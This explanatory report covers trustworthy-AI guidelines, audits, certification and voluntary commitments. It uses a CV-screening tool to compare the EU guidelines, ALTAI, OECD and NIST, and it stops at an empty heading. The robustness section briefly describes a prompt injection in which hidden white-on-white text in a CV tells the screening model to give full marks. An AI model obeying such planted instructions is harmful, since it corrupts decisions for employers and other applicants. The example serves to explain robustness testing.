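# Guidelines, Certification and Verifiable Claims for Trustworthy AI

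## The basic terms of trust, standards, audits and certificates

The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, in its 2019 guidelines, defined trustworthy AI as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. The phrase has since come to cover a wider effort by governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers to set out what would make an AI system, or the company behind it, worthy of trust, and how people outside the company could check. Much of the vocabulary for checking comes from older fields such as product safety and financial accounting, and it has become less precise in debates about AI. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) found that people often use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably.

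### An employer buys a CV-screening tool

Suppose an employer receives 4,000 applications for 20 graduate jobs and buys a tool to screen the CVs. The tool looks for certain words, skills or qualifications, scores each application, and rejects those below a threshold, possibly before any recruiter has read them. This sequence follows *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator. The maker says the tool is fair and accurate. How much of that can anyone check?

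The employer sees the scores but meets only the candidates the tool passed, so it cannot learn from its own experience whether the tool rejected good ones. It needs evidence from the maker to find out, and the contract may not entitle it to any. The ICO audited makers of hiring tools, with their consent, between August 2023 and May 2024. Its *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that some makers had tried to pass all responsibility for legal compliance to the recruiters, usually under vague contracts.

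Applicants know even less. Each sees only their own result, and a pattern of unfair rejections shows up only across many. UK employers must tell applicants when software makes a decision without real human involvement, and applicants can contest the decision and ask a person to review it. These rights are of little use to applicants who don't know that software made the decision. The UK regulator, the ICO, spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. It concluded that many employers who automate hiring probably rely on solely automated decisions, and that they need to inform candidates better. The employers had volunteered to talk, so actual practice is probably, if anything, worse than these findings suggest.

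A regulator can examine how an AI tool works internally. The ICO's auditors read design documents and system specifications and interviewed technical staff. They found gaps in accuracy testing, search functions that let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics, and tools that guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity, sometimes from the name alone. Buyers could not have learned this from marketing material. The auditors made 296 recommendations, and the makers accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. But the audits dealt only with data-protection law, and they covered each tool only as it was at the time.

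Courts offer a slower way to scrutinize AI systems. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday, which makes human-resources software, must face claims that its AI unlawfully screened out people applying for jobs at other companies.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude a person takes towards another person or thing. Trustworthiness is a property of that person or thing, and it does not depend on anybody's attitude. For example, an employer may trust a hiring tool that picks badly, while applicants may distrust one that picks well. Good marketing raises trust, but only evidence about the tool and its maker bears on whether they deserve it.

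Some philosophers object that machines are not the kind of thing people can trust. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that to trust someone is to expect them to act out of goodwill or because they ought to, and to feel betrayed if they do not. On this view, people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it, because it has no goodwill and cannot bear responsibility. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* makes the same distinction for medicine. Ryan also worries that talk of trustworthy machines diverts responsibility from the people who build and use them. Accepting these arguments changes little for the employer, which still has to find out whether the tool is reliable and whether the maker is honest.

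### From a principle to a certificate

*Conformity assessment* (2020) defines most of the terms used for checking. It is the official vocabulary of ISO and IEC, the two organisations that run the worldwide system of technical standards. Its central term, conformity assessment, means showing that something meets stated requirements. The table sets out eight common terms and applies each to the CV tool, with invented numbers.

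| Term | Meaning | On the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A broad value that should guide conduct | "Treat candidates fairly" |
| Guideline | Non-binding advice on how to follow a principle | Advice to compare pass rates for men and women before launch and after every update |
| Standard | A published specification against which someone can check a product, process or organisation | A method for calculating pass rates, with a floor: the lowest group's rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's |
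| Law | A binding rule that courts or public authorities enforce | A duty to tell applicants about automated decisions |
| Evaluation | Any measurement or analysis of a system or organisation | A test on 2,000 old applications, in which 50% of men and 30% of women pass |
| Audit | A structured examination against criteria, ending in a reported finding | An assessor repeats the test, reads the maker's records and reports a ratio of 30 to 50, or 60%, which misses the floor |
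| Certification | A written attestation by an independent body that stated requirements are met | After the maker has fixed the tool, the body issues a certificate for version 4 |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that a certifying body is competent and impartial | A national accreditation body confirms that the certifier is fit to assess hiring software |

Principles and guidelines are soft law, which Ienca and Vayena (2020) define in *AI Ethics Guidelines* as documents that set norms and may persuade but are not legally enforceable. Standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Even a binding law can have little effect. New York City passed a law in 2021 that mandates audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 article from the Center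 for Democracy and Technology.

An evaluation can be open-ended, but under the ISO/IEC definition of an audit, someone must fix the requirements before it begins. An auditor therefore cannot yet test whether a tool is "fair and accurate", but can test the claim that "in 2025 the pass rate for women was at least 80% of the rate for men". This is a verifiable claim because evidence could show it to be false. It is also a narrow claim. A tool that tossed a coin for every applicant would pass men and women at the same rate and easily meet the 80% threshold, but it would be useless to the employer. Fairness and accuracy need separate tests because passing one is no evidence of passing the other.

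ISO/IEC also distinguish the checking of claims by time. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, while validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. Checking the maker's figures for last year's applicants at other firms is verification. The employer cares about validation, which addresses whether the tool will work on its own applicants. Writers on AI seldom distinguish the two terms.

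A certificate gives assurance that a tool met stated requirements, but ISO/IEC note that this assurance is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee. It therefore offers less protection than many buyers assume. Its value depends on what the requirements were and which version of the tool the certifier examined.

### First, second and third parties

The type of assessment depends on who does the checking. In a first-party assessment, the maker tests its own tool. In a second-party assessment, the employer tests it as a buyer, or sends someone to do so on its behalf. In a third-party assessment, the tester is independent of the maker and has no interest in using the tool. Under ISO/IEC definitions, a maker that attests to its own product issues a declaration, and only a third party can issue a certification.

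Sources differ on how to classify an assessor whom the maker pays. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, the test is whether the maker controls the assessor. A consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control does first-party work, even if the consultant belongs to another firm, while an assessor who is paid by the maker but not controlled by it can count as a third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes audits by the developer's contractors, including the big accounting firms, as second-party, and reserves "third party" for auditors who have no contract with the developer. The same paid audit of the CV tool could therefore be first-, second- or third-party work, depending on the facts and the definition used.

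Regulators are also hard to classify as second or third parties. ISO/IEC list consumer-protection regulators among the bodies that represent users, which makes their checks second-party. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) treat the US Food and Drug Administration's review of a medical AI tool as a third-party audit. They add that journalists and academics have exposed many of the worst failures in automated systems, but do not conventionally count as auditors because no one engaged them to do an audit.

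Given this confusion, Raji and colleagues seem right to advise looking at how an assessment is actually arranged rather than what it is called. They mention HireVue, a hiring-software company that hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its product. HireVue controlled publication, and conflicting accounts of the result followed. Bogen suggests asking whether the company decides which systems the assessor sees, which questions the assessor may ask, and how much of the findings is made public.

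### A system, a process or an organisation

An assessor of the CV tool could examine three different things. The first is the system itself, which the assessor can test by feeding it applications and studying the scores. The second is a process, such as the steps the maker follows to test each new version before release. The third is the organisation, including who can stop a release, how well the company guards applicants' data, and what happens to an employee who reports a fault.

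Assessment results for one thing, whether a product version, a process or an organisation, do not carry over to another. A test in March gives direct evidence about the March version of a tool, but the maker may update it in April. Evidence that the maker's testing process is sound gives some reason to expect that the April version is all right too, but it does not include pass rates, and a company can follow a careful procedure and still release a biased tool. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, uses the term "abstraction error" for judging a part in isolation and taking the answer for the whole. It recommends auditing whole organisations, partly because a model can do harm inside a company that has never released it.

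### Developers, providers and deployers

So far "the maker" has meant a single company, but the CV tool may well run on a language model trained by another company, the model's developer. Under the EU's AI Act, the firm that puts the CV tool on the market under its own name is the tool's provider, and the employer who uses it at work is the deployer. Brundage and colleagues use "deploy" differently. For them, a company deploys a system when it makes the system available for use, so the firm selling the CV tool would be deploying it. UK data-protection law distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to process personal data, from the processor, who acts on the controller's instructions. The ICO found that several makers of hiring tools had wrongly classed themselves as processors and had then neglected the duties of a controller.

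The language model underlying the CV tool is a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of this kind. Laws identify these companies by revenue and by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Brundage and colleagues prefer to use capability, and count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The firm selling the CV tool is far from being a frontier developer by either definition, but it still inherits any faults in the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a firm is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model.

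### Why guidelines multiplied after 2016

Principles and guidelines spread before the other instruments. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched for documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI and found 84, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Most of the rest came from universities, international bodies, charities and professional associations. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced 34. No African or South American country had issued one of its own.

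Jobin and colleagues attribute the surge to the rapid growth of AI research and of the market for it. The public worried about lost jobs, malicious use and biased decisions. Governments and international organisations responded by appointing expert committees, often to draft policy documents, and companies such as Google and SAP published principles in 2018. Jobin and colleagues also think the issuers have a strong interest in shaping AI ethics to suit their own priorities, and they cite critics who suspect companies of using non-binding rules to avoid binding ones. These explanations are plausible, but the survey counted documents and did not study motives.

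Five principles appeared in more than half of the documents: transparency in 73 of the 84, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. Trust appeared in only 28, and no principle appeared in all 84. When Ienca and Vayena repeated the exercise in early 2020 with 116 documents, they found that the same five were the most common and that, again, none appeared in every document. They too found few issuers in the global south, though they searched only in seven European languages, which may partly explain this.

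The issuers agreed less than the counts suggest. Almost all favoured transparency, but some wanted companies to disclose source code, others how they use data, and others the limits of the system. These are very different demands for the CV tool, and an applicant who received its source code would probably understand the tool no better. The issuers also disagreed on how to achieve transparency. Jobin and colleagues found that calls for audits came mainly from data-protection offices and non-profit organisations, while proposals for technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

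## What trustworthy-AI guidelines require

In its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI set out to give organisations guidance they could put into practice, rather than another list of values. The guidance moves from rights and principles to requirements, and then to questions about a particular system. The European Commission had set up the group in June 2018, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. An open consultation on the draft drew more than 500 comments. The group presented the final text on 8 April 2019, and the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) gives an official summary.

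The guidelines are the group's own work. They are not Commission policy and have no legal force. However, the Commission referred to them in a communication on building trust in AI, which it issued the day the guidelines were published. *Ethics Guidelines for AI* (Gasparotti and Hoffmann, 2019) examines the guidelines. EU lawmakers later turned several of the requirements into legal duties.

### Lawful, ethical and robust

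The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. A lawful system respects all the laws that apply to it, and an ethical one respects ethical principles and values. Robustness depends on both the technology and its social setting, because a well-meant system can still do harm by accident. For example, a CV-screening tool that misreads any CV laid out in two columns is not robust, even if it obeys every law. A tool that reads every CV correctly but marks down everyone who has ever been out of work for a year probably breaks no law, but it could still be unethical.

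The group's definition of trustworthy AI includes compliance with the law, but its guidelines address only the ethical and robust components and assume that everybody already complies with the law. This is understandable because the relevant law differs between countries and sectors, and an advisory committee has no authority to interpret it. But an employer who has read the guidelines in full still does not know whether its hiring tool is legal. The legal and ethical components also overlap, since privacy and non-discrimination are listed as ethical requirements but are also legal duties in the EU.

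The expert group's 2018 draft had only two components, "ethical purpose" (which included obeying the law) and technical robustness. It listed five principles and ten requirements, while the final text has four and seven. Most of the reduction came from merging items. Robustness and safety became one requirement, as did privacy and data governance. The final text dropped the principle "Do good" and added a requirement for societal and environmental well-being, which had no counterpart among the draft's ten requirements and may retain some of the idea of doing good. The group's members also disagreed over "red lines", meaning AI applications that nobody should build, and the published text softened the term to "critical concerns".

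### Four principles, and what to do when they conflict

The group derived its four principles from the fundamental rights in the EU's treaties and charter. Respect for human autonomy means that AI should not coerce, deceive or manipulate people, and should leave them real choices. Prevention of harm covers harm to people's minds and dignity as well as their bodies. It requires particular care where one side has much more power or information than the other, such as between an employer and a job applicant.

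Fairness in the guidelines is both substantive and procedural. Substantive fairness means that benefits and costs are distributed justly and that people are free from unfair bias. Procedural fairness means that people can contest a decision and have it corrected, which requires that they can find out who is accountable for it. An applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected, but who got a proper review within a week, was treated unfairly only in the substantive sense.

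Explicability means that organisations should be open about what a system is for and what it can do, and should be able to explain its decisions, as far as possible, to the people they affect. When nobody can say why a model gave a particular output, which is known as a "black box" case, the group relies on other measures, such as keeping records that let someone trace a decision and opening the system to auditors.

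The principles can conflict, and the group says that no fixed solution exists. Its example is predictive policing, which may prevent harm by reducing crime but may also need surveillance that intrudes on people's liberty. The group's draft gave two more examples, that transparency can help people misuse a system and that finding and correcting bias can conflict with privacy. The CV tool has both problems. If the maker publishes which words raise a score, applicants will paste them into their CVs. Checking whether the tool rejects disabled applicants more often requires knowing who is disabled, which many applicants would rather not tell a prospective employer.

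The guidelines offer a procedure for such conflicts. The organisation should identify the interests at stake, weigh them on evidence instead of intuition, record its reasons, name someone accountable for the choice, and keep the choice under review. Some rights, including human dignity, must not be weighed against other interests, and if no acceptable trade-off exists, the organisation should not go ahead with the system in that form. The procedure is sensible, and an outsider could check that the written reasons exist and mention the obvious objections. But two makers could settle the same conflict in opposite ways, document their choices equally well, and both follow the guidelines.

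### The seven requirements

The seven requirements turn the principles into tasks for organisations. The group gave the requirements equal weight. It expected developers to build them in, deployers to ensure that the products they use meet them, and everyone else to know about them and be able to insist on them.

Human agency and oversight is the first requirement on the list. People should know when a decision or advice comes from an algorithm, and organisations should guard against relying on it too much. For example, a recruiter who has seen 500 sensible scores in a row will be tempted to stop reading the CVs.

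For oversight, the group distinguishes three arrangements. It repeated the definitions in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), the High-Level Expert Group's final set of questions for organisations:

- With a human in the loop, people can intervene in every decision the system makes. For 4,000 applications, at two minutes each, that would take a recruiter about 133 hours. The guidelines concede that this arrangement is often neither possible nor desirable.
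- With a human on the loop, people can intervene while they design the system, and they monitor it once it is running. A recruiter might watch the daily pass rates, read a sample of the rejected CVs, and stop the tool if something looks wrong.
- With a human in command, people can oversee everything the system does, including its wider social and legal effects, and decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. The head of recruitment might keep the tool away from senior posts, or let recruiters overrule its scores.

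This vocabulary is still in use. For example, the OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, includes a section on human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls in its framework for examiners who look at how banks use AI. But the definitions have a weakness, because all three describe only what people are able to do. A recruiter who could step in at every decision but never does still counts as a human in the loop. The guidelines partly make up for this by adding that a system needs more testing and stricter governance when people can exercise less oversight.

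Technical robustness and safety covers resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. An applicant might attack a CV tool simply by adding white text on a white background that instructs the language model to award full marks. As a fallback, the tool could pass applications to a human reader whenever its confidence is low. If the maker cannot eliminate errors, the tool should at least indicate how likely they are.

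Under privacy and data governance, the group wants organisations to keep data secret, maintain its quality and control who can see it. For a hiring tool, quality may matter more than secrecy, because a tool trained on ten years of one firm's hiring decisions learns that firm's habits, including the bad ones.

The group's transparency requirement covers traceability (records of the data, the model and the decisions), explanations, and honest communication about what the system can and cannot do. People should also know when they are talking to a machine.

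The requirement of diversity, non-discrimination and fairness covers more than a comparison of pass rates can show. Organisations should also make systems accessible to people with disabilities and consult the people those systems affect. If the application form does not work with a screen reader, for example, blind applicants may give up before applying, and the pass rates will not include them.

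Societal and environmental well-being is the broadest of the seven requirements and the hardest to define precisely. It covers energy use and effects on work, skills and democracy. The maker of a single CV tool can measure how much electricity it uses, but could not find out most of its wider effects.

Accountability, the seventh requirement, makes it possible to check the other six. Organisations should report and reduce harmful effects, document their trade-offs, and give people a way to get redress. Independent auditors should be able to examine systems that affect fundamental rights, although the expert group adds that this does not always mean publishing information about business models or intellectual property. This leaves what an auditor may see largely open to dispute.

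### Methods, and the limits of certification

The guidelines divide the methods for meeting the requirements into technical and non-technical ones. The technical methods include writing rules into a system's architecture for what it must always or never do, such as never using an applicant's date of birth, and having a separate process watch for violations. Designers can also build in legal and ethical norms from the start, use techniques for explaining the system's outputs, and publish indicators of its quality. They can test it early and often, with testers who are as varied as possible, some of whom try to break it.

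The non-technical methods are regulation, codes of conduct, standards, certification, internal governance (for example, an ethics officer or board), training, consultation with those affected, and diverse design teams. The group did not rank the methods or give evidence on how well any of them works, so an organisation with a limited budget gets no help choosing between more testing and an ethics board.

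Most people will never be able to judge how an AI system works or how it affects them, so the group suggested that organisations could certify to the public that a system is transparent, accountable and fair, using standards written for each field and AI technique. It added that certification can never replace responsibility, and that disclaimers, reviews and ways of getting redress must accompany it.

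The guidelines do not argue that last point at length, but several reasons support it. The maker and the employer keep making choices after certification, such as which update to install, where to set the threshold, and whether to look into a complaint. A rejected applicant needs somebody who can reverse the decision, and a certifier cannot do that. A maker that could transfer its responsibility to the certifier by paying for certification would also have less reason to look for faults.

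"Transparent, accountable and fair", like the CV tool maker's "fair and accurate", can't be tested until someone turns it into precise requirements. The group left that work to standards writers.

### From a pilot to ALTAI

The guidelines ended with a trial version of an assessment list, which set out questions under each requirement. From 26 June to 1 December 2019 the Commission invited anyone interested to try it, and more than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). Participants could fill in a technical or non-technical version of an online questionnaire, or send examples of good practice through an online forum. The expert group also drew on fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies.

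The web version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, includes the High-Level Expert Group's account of the feedback it received, which identified problems with the list's feasibility, content and structure, and with its relation to existing rules. In response, the group cut the number of questions, removed overlaps and let users skip questions that an earlier answer had made irrelevant. It also said that it had clearly separated legal obligations from recommendations and limited adjectives that were open to interpretation.

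The last two repairs appear only partial in the offline version that the expert group published on 17 July 2020. Under privacy, the group lists measures "some of which are mandatory" under the EU's data-protection law, but does not mark which ones. Elsewhere it still asks whether logging is "adequate" and whether a procedure is "proper". The online version has extra explanatory notes, which may help with both problems. A larger limitation is that the pilot gathered opinions about the list but did not test whether organisations that used it went on to build better systems. Such a test would have been much harder to do, but a buyer would want to know the result.

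ALTAI is meant for developers and deployers to assess their own systems. An organisation should first carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers matters such as discrimination, children's rights and freedom of expression. It should then go through the questions with people from different parts of the business, such as data scientists, lawyers, buyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. It may leave out questions that don't fit its system and add others. The group's members decline to guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the seven requirements.

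### The CV tool meets the assessment list

The table applies one shortened ALTAI question from each requirement to the CV tool. The checks in the third column are illustrations and do not come from the expert group.

| Requirement | Question | What an outsider could check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Have the people who oversee the tool had specific training in doing so? | Training records, and how often recruiters overrule a score | Whether the training was good enough |
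| Technical robustness and safety | Is there a way to tell when a change to the tool calls for a new review? | The written rule, and whether the latest version went through it | How big a change has to be |
| Privacy and data governance | Has the organisation done a data protection impact assessment? | Whether the document exists, when somebody wrote it and what it covers | Whether the use of the data is proportionate |
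| Transparency | Can the organisation trace which model or rules led to a decision? | The records for 50 rejected applications, picked at random | Very little, if the records are complete |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Does the organisation measure fairness, as it has defined it, in numbers? | The measurement, by repeating it on the same applications | Whether it chose the right definition |
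| Societal and environmental well-being | Could the tool cause staff to lose skills? | Almost nothing in advance; years later, how well recruiters read CVs without the tool | The forecast |
| Accountability | Can independent third parties audit the tool? | An auditor can try | How much access is enough |

Outsiders work best with records and tests they can repeat. The traceability question is probably the strongest of the seven, because an assessor can choose the cases and the maker cannot prepare for them. The skills question is the weakest, because it calls for a prediction, and an honest maker and a careless one could give the same answer. For the other five, an assessor can establish that something exists or happened, but somebody then has to decide whether it was good enough.

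For nearly every check in the table, an outsider needs the maker or the employer to hand over documents, data or access. An applicant without these can observe hardly any of what the checks cover. They can report whether anybody told them that an algorithm was involved, which another ALTAI question covers.

An organisation can give good answers to the ALTAI questions and still have a bad tool. Most of the questions are about whether it considered something or put a process in place, and the list sets no pass mark. The tool in the earlier example passed 50% of men and 30% of women. Its maker could truthfully answer that it has a definition of fairness, considered other definitions, measures the result and has a channel for complaints. The list would not require it to report the 30% figure.

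In ALTAI, the expert group writes that organisations must, as far as possible, explain AI decisions to the people affected, whom ALTAI calls "subjects". But the two questions that follow are about whether the organisation has explained decisions to "users" and whether it surveys those users on their understanding. The users of a CV tool are recruiters, so its maker could answer yes to both questions even if rejected applicants receive no explanation.

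ALTAI should not be judged as an audit, because the group wanted to provoke reflection and had warned in its draft that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes". The list looks useful for that purpose. The UK auditors described earlier found hiring tools with gaps in their accuracy testing, and a maker that worked honestly through ALTAI's questions on accuracy would probably have noticed such gaps. But ALTAI cannot give an outsider a reason to believe the maker, because the maker picks the questions, answers them and keeps the result. This makes it first-party assessment by the definitions given earlier. Two completed lists are also not comparable, because each organisation may have left out different parts.

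One question does rely on an outside party's assessment: whether the system has a cybersecurity certificate or complies with specific security standards. In 2020, organisations could cite existing standards and certifiers for security, but they had little to cite for most of the other questions.

### The OECD principles and the NIST framework

Two other documents are often cited alongside the EU guidelines. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. The five principles cover inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Governments adopted them, and a second set of recommendations covers government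 policy on matters such as research and skills.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its framework at the direction of a 2020 act of Congress and released it on 26 January 2023. In *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), NIST gives seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- validity and reliability, meaning that the system does the job it is meant for and does it consistently
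- safety
- security, together with resilience when something goes wrong
- accountability and transparency
- explanations of how the system works and what its outputs mean
- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias under control

The number matches the EU's by coincidence, and the two lists do not line up item by item.

All three documents call for AI that is safe, secure, transparent, fair and respectful of privacy, with somebody accountable for it. They overlap partly because NIST adapted its description of an AI system from the OECD's. None of them binds a company, and none sets a numerical threshold that the CV tool could meet or miss.

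The differences are mostly in emphasis, but some would matter to the employer. NIST lists validity and reliability first, whereas the EU group treats accuracy as one topic within one requirement. A hiring tool that chose candidates at random would fail NIST's first characteristic, while a reader of the EU guidelines would take longer to find the problem. Human oversight is first on the EU's list but is not among NIST's seven characteristics. The EU group also made effects on society and the environment a requirement, and the OECD put them in its first principle, but NIST treats social responsibility and sustainability as background concepts rather than characteristics.

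NIST also gives more attention to how an organisation should manage the work, which it divides into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the CV tool, governing would mean deciding who is in charge of its risks, mapping would mean working out whom it affects and how, measuring would include the pass rates, and managing would mean acting on the measurements. Governing applies across the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to a single system. This approach is closer to ordinary business practice than the EU group's, which starts from fundamental rights, and is probably easier for a company to adopt. The drawback is that a company sets its own tolerance for risk, whereas the EU group holds that some rights are not open to trade-offs.

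The NIST framework is also unsettled. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, whereas the OECD had added misinformation to its principles a year earlier. NIST describes version 1.0 as "being revised" on its page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), but no finished revision had appeared by early December 2026. Meanwhile, NIST has kept building on the old version. In April 2026 it published a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, which is a version of the framework adapted to that use. By the end of September it had renamed its general page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017), but still listed the framework there under its original name. For hiring tools, changes related to the fairness characteristic could matter most. The characteristic doesn't use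 any of the words the White House wants removed, but much of the surrounding guidance on bias may be harder to keep.

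## The objection that guidelines do not bind anyone

Guidelines, codes and pledges have no legal force, and critics often dismiss them for that reason alone. These critics argue that a company loses nothing by ignoring a guideline, that the wording is too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has ignored it, that the companies a guideline should restrain help to write it, and that guidelines delay or replace laws. These four arguments need different evidence, and a guideline can be open to one but not the others. For example, a pledge to publish test results every January would be clear but still carry no penalty.

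### A breach costs nothing

Klöver and Fanta point out in *No red lines* that companies face no legal consequences for violating the EU guidelines. How much this matters depends on what people and companies do when they face no penalty.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, affects developers' decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the ACM code was the backbone, and showed them a short version of it. Everyone then read 11 dilemmas,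 many adapted from questions on a programmers' forum, and for each one chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. In one dilemma, participants chose between copying company data to a personal drive to work at home and staying late at the office. About 84% of the professionals chose to stay late, whether or not they had seen the code.

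This is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. The comparison group was also told that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics. The groups were also small. On a question that split the professionals evenly, the two groups would have had to differ by nearly 20 percentage points to reach significance, even before the correction for running 11 tests. The experiment would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed one decision in ten. Participants also reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no effect. Their own result is good evidence that merely reading a code has no large effect, but we can infer little from it about a code that an employer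 trains people in and enforces.

A side result of the experiment supports the critics better. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software cheated official tests. The scandal had cost Volkswagen about $30 billion. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would write such software, while some of the others said they would. The researchers didn't assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. But the result fits the idea that people pay more attention to a known disaster than to a list of principles.

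For companies, the best evidence comes from pledges to the White House. Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Their promises included having people attack their models to find faults (red-teaming), reporting what the models can and cannot do, and protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

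The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero.

A company can score zero without having broken a promise, because a zero means only that Wang and colleagues did not find sufficient public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a careful company might well keep its security arrangements private. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Other companies may get too much credit, because the study has no baseline. A company that was already red-teaming its models before July 2023 gets full credit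 for continuing.

We therefore can't tell from the study how many promises companies broke, or whether the pledges changed anything. It does show that, 17 months after the first companies signed, an outsider could confirm only about half of what the average signatory had promised. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the commitments. Penalties alone would not have fixed this, because a breach has to be detected before anyone can punish it.

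At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made further promises, including to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. These scores are low, but the companies had not agreed to meet those criteria, and all twelve had kept their promise to publish a framework.

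### Agreement on words, disagreement on meaning

Mittelstadt (2019) argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that consensus on high-level principles can hide deep political and moral disagreement. For example, almost everyone wants AI to be fair, partly because the word is too vague to commit them to much.

Suppose 100 people from each of two towns apply for a driving job, and 40 from one town and 20 from the other hold the required licence. A CV-screening tool that passes every licence-holder and nobody else treats equally qualified people alike. But one town's pass rate is half the other's, far below the 80% floor in the earlier example. The tool's maker and a critic can therefore cite the same guideline to support opposite conclusions about whether the tool is fair.

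Abstract principles have nevertheless proved useful in medicine. The High-Level Expert Group on AI borrowed four of the five principles in its 2018 draft from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, preserve autonomy and be fair. Mittelstadt gives four reasons to doubt that the approach will work as well for AI:

- Doctors and patients broadly share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers mostly work for companies and have no comparable duty to the people their systems affect. The maker of a CV tool serves the employer who buys it, not the applicants.
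- Medicine has a long professional history, which has produced detailed norms about what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many fields and have no such shared tradition.
- Medicine has tried and tested ways to turn principles into practice, such as ethics committees and review boards. AI has few methods with a comparable record.
- A doctor who behaves badly can lose their licence or face a malpractice suit. Most AI developers need no licence, and no professional body can stop them working.

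Mittelstadt's argument requires only that medicine has better ways than AI development to settle what a principle means in a particular case. It allows for doctors who disagree about hard cases and for the many hospitals that exist to make a profit. Some of the differences between the two fields look easier to remove than others. Governments could license developers of high-risk systems, and standards bodies could develop and test methods. But an employer who wants a cheap shortlist and an applicant who wants a careful reading would still have different aims.

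The White House commitments show the problem with vague promises. One committed companies "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children, and it is hard to say what would break it. Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria before they could score any company, and different criteria might have produced a different ranking. The scope was also odd, because the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier. A company that stayed behind the leaders could hardly break it. The September text instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

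Opinions differ on whether the EU guidelines are vague. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that stakeholders had welcomed their practical nature, and Klöver and Fanta found them "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier codes. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group, called them "deliberately vague" in an op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* quotes at length. Both views have some merit, since the guidelines are fairly specific about what an organisation should consider but much less specific about what it must not do.

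The number of guidelines makes the problem worse. Molavi Vasse'i (2019), in *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, warns of "ethics shopping", in which a company picks whichever principles best justify what it already does. She would have preferred to build on human rights law, which is already binding and has an established way to resolve conflicts between rights. That would narrow the choice of principles, though a company would still have to predict how a court would weigh privacy against non-discrimination for its product, and the court could rule that the company was wrong.

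### How "red lines" became "critical concerns"

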